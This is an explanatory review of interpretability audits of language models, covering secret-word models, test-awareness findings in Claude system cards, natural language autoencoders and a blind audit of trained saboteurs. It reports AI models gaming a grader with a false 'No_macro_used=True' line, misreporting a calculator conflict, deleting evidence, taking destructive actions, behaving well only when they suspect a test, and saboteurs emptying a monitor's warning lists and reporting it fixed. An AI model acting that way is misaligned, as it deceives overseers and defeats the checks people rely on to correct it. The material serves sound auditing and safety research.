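Models trained to keep a secret word are the clearest example. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained hints about the word but never the word itself. To give good hints in new conversations, a model had to infer the word and represent it internally.

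The group's later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), includes a model whose word was "gold". When a user wrote "Clue me in", which has nothing to do with gold, the researchers applied the logit lens to the tokens that open the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. "Gold" came first in the resulting list of tokens, and translations of it appeared further down. Readings from the original Gemma did not help an auditor guess the word, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning.

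Karvonen and colleagues also got their best secret-word results from a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle named the secret word 47% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were correct, but only 19% of cases had such an answer. Repeating a question can filter out invented answers, but it can't reveal a causal link that the tool almost never reports.

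Even a secret word stands out only while the model is using it. When users demanded the word outright, none of the techniques in the later study worked well, apparently because the model could refuse without representing the word. In an earlier draft of that study, white-box tools did unrealistically well, which the researchers traced to training the model without ordinary chat data. They then added ten times as much chat data as secret-word data to the training set.

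The tools were not clearly necessary either. In the first study, the logit lens's top five guesses included the secret word on at least one of ten prompts for 75% of the models. Another language model that only read the hints guessed the word for 95% of the models, with one guess per prompt.

*Pando* supports the team's explanation, because SAE features and the logit lens failed there on planted rules that depend on ordinary fields in the prompt, with no concept out of place. But white-box tools also failed to help on many of the AuditBench models, so the contrast between planted and natural behaviours is less sharp than the team implies.

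### Objections to the test

The predictors could read activations but not change them. The team ruled out steering and activation patching because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result was being predicted. An auditor can use both methods, so the result is evidence against relying on activation readings alone, not against white-box methods in general.

It is also possible that the activations contain the causal link but the tools fail to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words. If the link is there, better training could help, perhaps using CHIVE's data. If it isn't, auditors will need tools that examine the weights or the connections between layers. The team did not test gradient methods such as RelP, which had modest success in *Pando* and would be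 a natural next step.

Another objection is that CHIVE studies only causes that a prompt edit can reveal, so an auditor could make the edit instead of using the tool. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the test fair but says it does not represent the strongest case for interpretability. The researcher's example is a model that avoids causing serious harm because it recognises that it is in a safety test, but never writes this down. To check that by editing the prompt, an auditor would have to write a dangerous scenario realistic enough to fool the model, which is very hard.

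A reader of the same post asked whether some of the behaviours involve too little processing for a tool to detect. For instance, when Qwen3-8B was given a list of shows to choose from, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when that show was listed first, but in 4 of 30 when it was listed last. Its written reasoning cited the show's fame. The reader suggested that the model may simply have learned that lists tend to start with the best item.

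These are good reasons not to generalise too far, but the harder cases often depend on the same kind of causal claim. Suppose a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. The team notes that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate. In their test, activation readings were poor evidence for causal claims like this, so they recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervention.

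CHIVE also provides little evidence about rare mechanisms. Every behaviour had to appear in at least 30% of answers to its prompt, and a claim counted as true only if there was a change of at least 50 points. The team would like to include less frequent behaviours, but measuring them would take many more answers per edit.

Some researchers see these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. CHIVE's claims already include the possible cause, so a tool gets no credit for suggesting one that nobody had considered, such as a show's position in a list. The team replies that suggesting causes is seldom the hard part. They expect that a leading language model could guess roughly the right cause of most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts, though they have tested this on only a few published examples. If each guess is easy to check by editing the prompt, a tool is useful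 only if it saves more work than its false leads create. The team does think tools could help by scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions when nobody has yet noticed a behaviour that needs explaining.

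## Audits of models before release

The CHIVE team could check each prediction by editing a prompt and counting the results. Developers who audit a new model often have no such check, because they want to know, for example, whether the model privately suspected it was being tested. Interpretability tools have still contributed to several of Anthropic's audits of its own models. They helped trace one odd behaviour to faulty training data, and they provided evidence that a model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But they mostly confirmed what the auditors already suspected.

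### Signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test

Developers often test a model with honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only for that reason. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in a set of 100 honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which Anthropic published with the model to report its abilities and risks, describes an attempt to measure how much this suspicion mattered. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a snapshot of the model saved partway through its later training. They then ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activity had grown between an early snapshot and the final model.

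The feature that grew most on the honeypots responded to fake or suspicious content. It also grew most on a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, while a feature for machine-generated text grew most on scenarios about blackmail. The researchers measured the honeypot features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain their growth. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

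In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the features that increased most were not the most important. In this audit, the feature that increased most was relevant, but the rest of the top ten included features for word fragments and JavaScript code.

As in adversarial decoding, the researchers also exaggerated the difference between two models' next-token scores:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

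Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference between its output scores and the old model's. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and sooner than the normal Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, it recognised a test that the normal model had not mentioned. Because the method needs only output scores, auditors could find signs of unspoken suspicion without reading activations.

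### Suppressing the suspicion

To test whether the suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

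| Scenarios | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with the most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing most of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and suppressing some had no effect on that rate. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength never led to a misaligned action, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. This control is weaker for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because their strengths were not matched to those of the random features. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to get large effects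 without making the answers incoherent.

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that it has been giving a company's private methods to students and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed. It normally refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction representing being tested, it deleted the files. An unstated suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have influenced its normal answer. But the steered model never discussed the deletion, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, so the steering may instead have made it reason less well.

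Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. The most effective direction therefore undid roughly three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on research sabotage. The three-quarters figure is probably somewhat high, because it comes from the best of 14 attempts.

Suppression had similar effects in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. In one, the model managed a mine and learned that toxic runoff was poisoning people downstream. Normally it called the situation a test and refused to take part. With the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it continued to maximise production. The steered models mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of their own.

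The features were much less useful for predicting what the model would do without steering. The researchers collected 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier snapshot of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It did not claim to understand how, and noted that suspecting a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It also said that even the steered versions generally behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Based on its alignment tests as a whole, it still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be among the most trustworthy models yet released. The finding did change how far the test scores could be trusted, and Anthropic called for more realistic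 tests. The transcripts already showed that the model suspected tests, and the white-box tools added an estimate of how much that suspicion affected its behaviour.

### Odd behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that describes activations in words. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and that the model still answered in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne.

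The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to a different language each time. In each conversation, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to consistently represent the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

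This finding is the most useful of those published because it led to a specific fault that a developer can correct. It is also one of the best supported, since the researchers could check the training data directly. However, only retraining without the faulty examples would show that they caused all the switching.

The researchers also examined a case of possible deception, in which they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem. The output referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

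They checked part of this explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the calculator's result. The graph supports the claim that the model had its own answer ready, but it is less informative about whether the model meant to deceive.

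The NLA also suggested a motive for a false statement Claude Mythos Preview made in its code during training. The task prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer code), but the model used one and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described the model as trying to mislead the grader, though the model never wrote that it was. An auditor could have spotted the false line by reading the code, but it would have been harder to tell whether the model had put it there for a grader.

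To test whether descriptions like this reflect something that affects behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the NLA's description to say "penalty" instead of "reward", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with random steering. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

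### Measuring unspoken suspicion

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so without mentioning a test, but the NLA described it as thinking that this "feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. They counted a response as suspicious if an automated grader found that any description referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

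Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare these results with. They instead checked whether the measured rate changed when the model's suspicion should have changed.

1. **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. On Anthropic's internal coding sessions it was 4%, or 2 of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Rates were also low on ordinary user conversations and on conversations flagged as harmful.
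2. **Steering.** On all six evaluations in the main steering test, steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate.
3. **Realism.** A Claude model rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more natural. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be chance.

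These checks are reasonable but leave other explanations open. One description that counted as suspicious was that the text was "consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known programming test. A model can recognise that a problem looks like a test question without believing it is being tested, and such recognition could produce the results of the first and third checks. The steering check is also not fully independent, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could have been describing what they had added.

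The comparison with real use also has a wide margin of error. With 2 of 50 sessions flagged, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate only a little above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding work.

On the blackmail test, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model expressed it. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. If the NLA would mention a test at 1 token in 100, a sample of 50 would catch it about 39% of the time, and at 1 token in 1,000 only about 5%. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's written remarks about one.

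Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken suspicion, but they recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test might also work. They prefer the NLA because asking invites the model to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model could lie. They plan to include the measure in future audits.

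### Whether the causes were easy to guess

*Would this change your answer?* tested whether auditors had needed the NLA to think of these causes. Three of its four researchers had also worked on the NLA study. The researchers took four of that study's findings, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked each of two older Claude models for its five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the NLA study came out, so the study's answers could not have been in their training data. The researchers repeated each request ten times.

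| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: cause guessed first | Opus 4.1: cause in first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause guessed first | Opus 4.5: cause in first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Choosing a rhyme in advance | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
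| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last row concerns a maths problem on which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 even though its working gave 24. Before they used the NLA, Anthropic's researchers already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data.

An auditor could therefore have asked a chatbot to explain the language switching, got the faulty-data explanation, and searched the training data for examples. This would have taken far fewer resources than training an NLA. The team adds that auditors begin with the ideas that a model may suspect it is being tested or reason about rewards, so a tool can only support those ideas.

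The check probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it is. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and they may have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. A list of guesses also doesn't include evidence about which one is right, whereas the early mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to look for a fault in training. Finally, someone had already noticed all four behaviours, so the check doesn't test whether a tool can draw attention to a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

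### Later system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that Anthropic used SAE features to investigate cases where the model left out concerning information about the company. The card also describes an "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents the two similarly, an active deception feature is weaker evidence that the model is lying.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. Telling a model that an action is wrong may not improve its behavior much if it already knows. But evidence that the model was aware does not show whether or how that awareness affected its decision, and the CHIVE experiments found that tools that read activations rarely reveal such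 causes.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The model also explicitly mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far, but Anthropic said the trend was worth watching closely.

Anthropic generally hedges such findings. *Would this change your answer?* notes that the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using interpretability on questions with no known answer, including whether a model had negative emotions it did not express, and that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

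Some outside readers want more caution about the audits as a whole. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that reading the model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it does not write down. White-box tools could help with both problems. The critique also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the NLA, which began as two copies of the model it describes and was trained on examples written by another Claude model.

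### A blind test with three saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested its audit procedure on models whose flaws it knew. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and the auditor had to distinguish them from two harmless versions.

To make the training examples, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan and trained on the remaining conversation. One saboteur was trained on conversations from a model told to do as much damage as possible. The other two were trained on those from a model told to be subtle, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically.

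The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, so their sabotage had a trigger, though an obvious one for Anthropic's own auditors. An auditing agent asked one saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored AI output. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the program was fixed.

The human auditor had two hours and classified all five models correctly. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated agent's overall report had exposed only the most destructive saboteur.

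All the evidence Treutlein and colleagues describe came from what the models wrote and did. The agent ran the conversations, sometimes wrote the start of a model's reply, and read the scratchpads, where one saboteur mentioned its "actual hidden goal". The test therefore supports black-box auditing of models that make little effort to hide, and provides no evidence about SAEs or NLAs. The auditor also missed a black-box clue. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside the assistant's role, one of the saboteurs continued with a plan to insert backdoors.

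The harmless models made the test harder than intended because their training had left them more likely to misbehave than the Claude models Anthropic releases. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. If the auditor had flagged every model that scored worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, it would have flagged all five models.

The test was easy in other respects, because each saboteur sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only makes plausible errors to be much harder to catch. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which their agents have not done well. They also warn that a saboteur could behave well whenever it recognises an audit. Measures of whether a model suspects an audit without saying so would be most valuable against such a saboteur, but this test did not include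 a saboteur of that kind.
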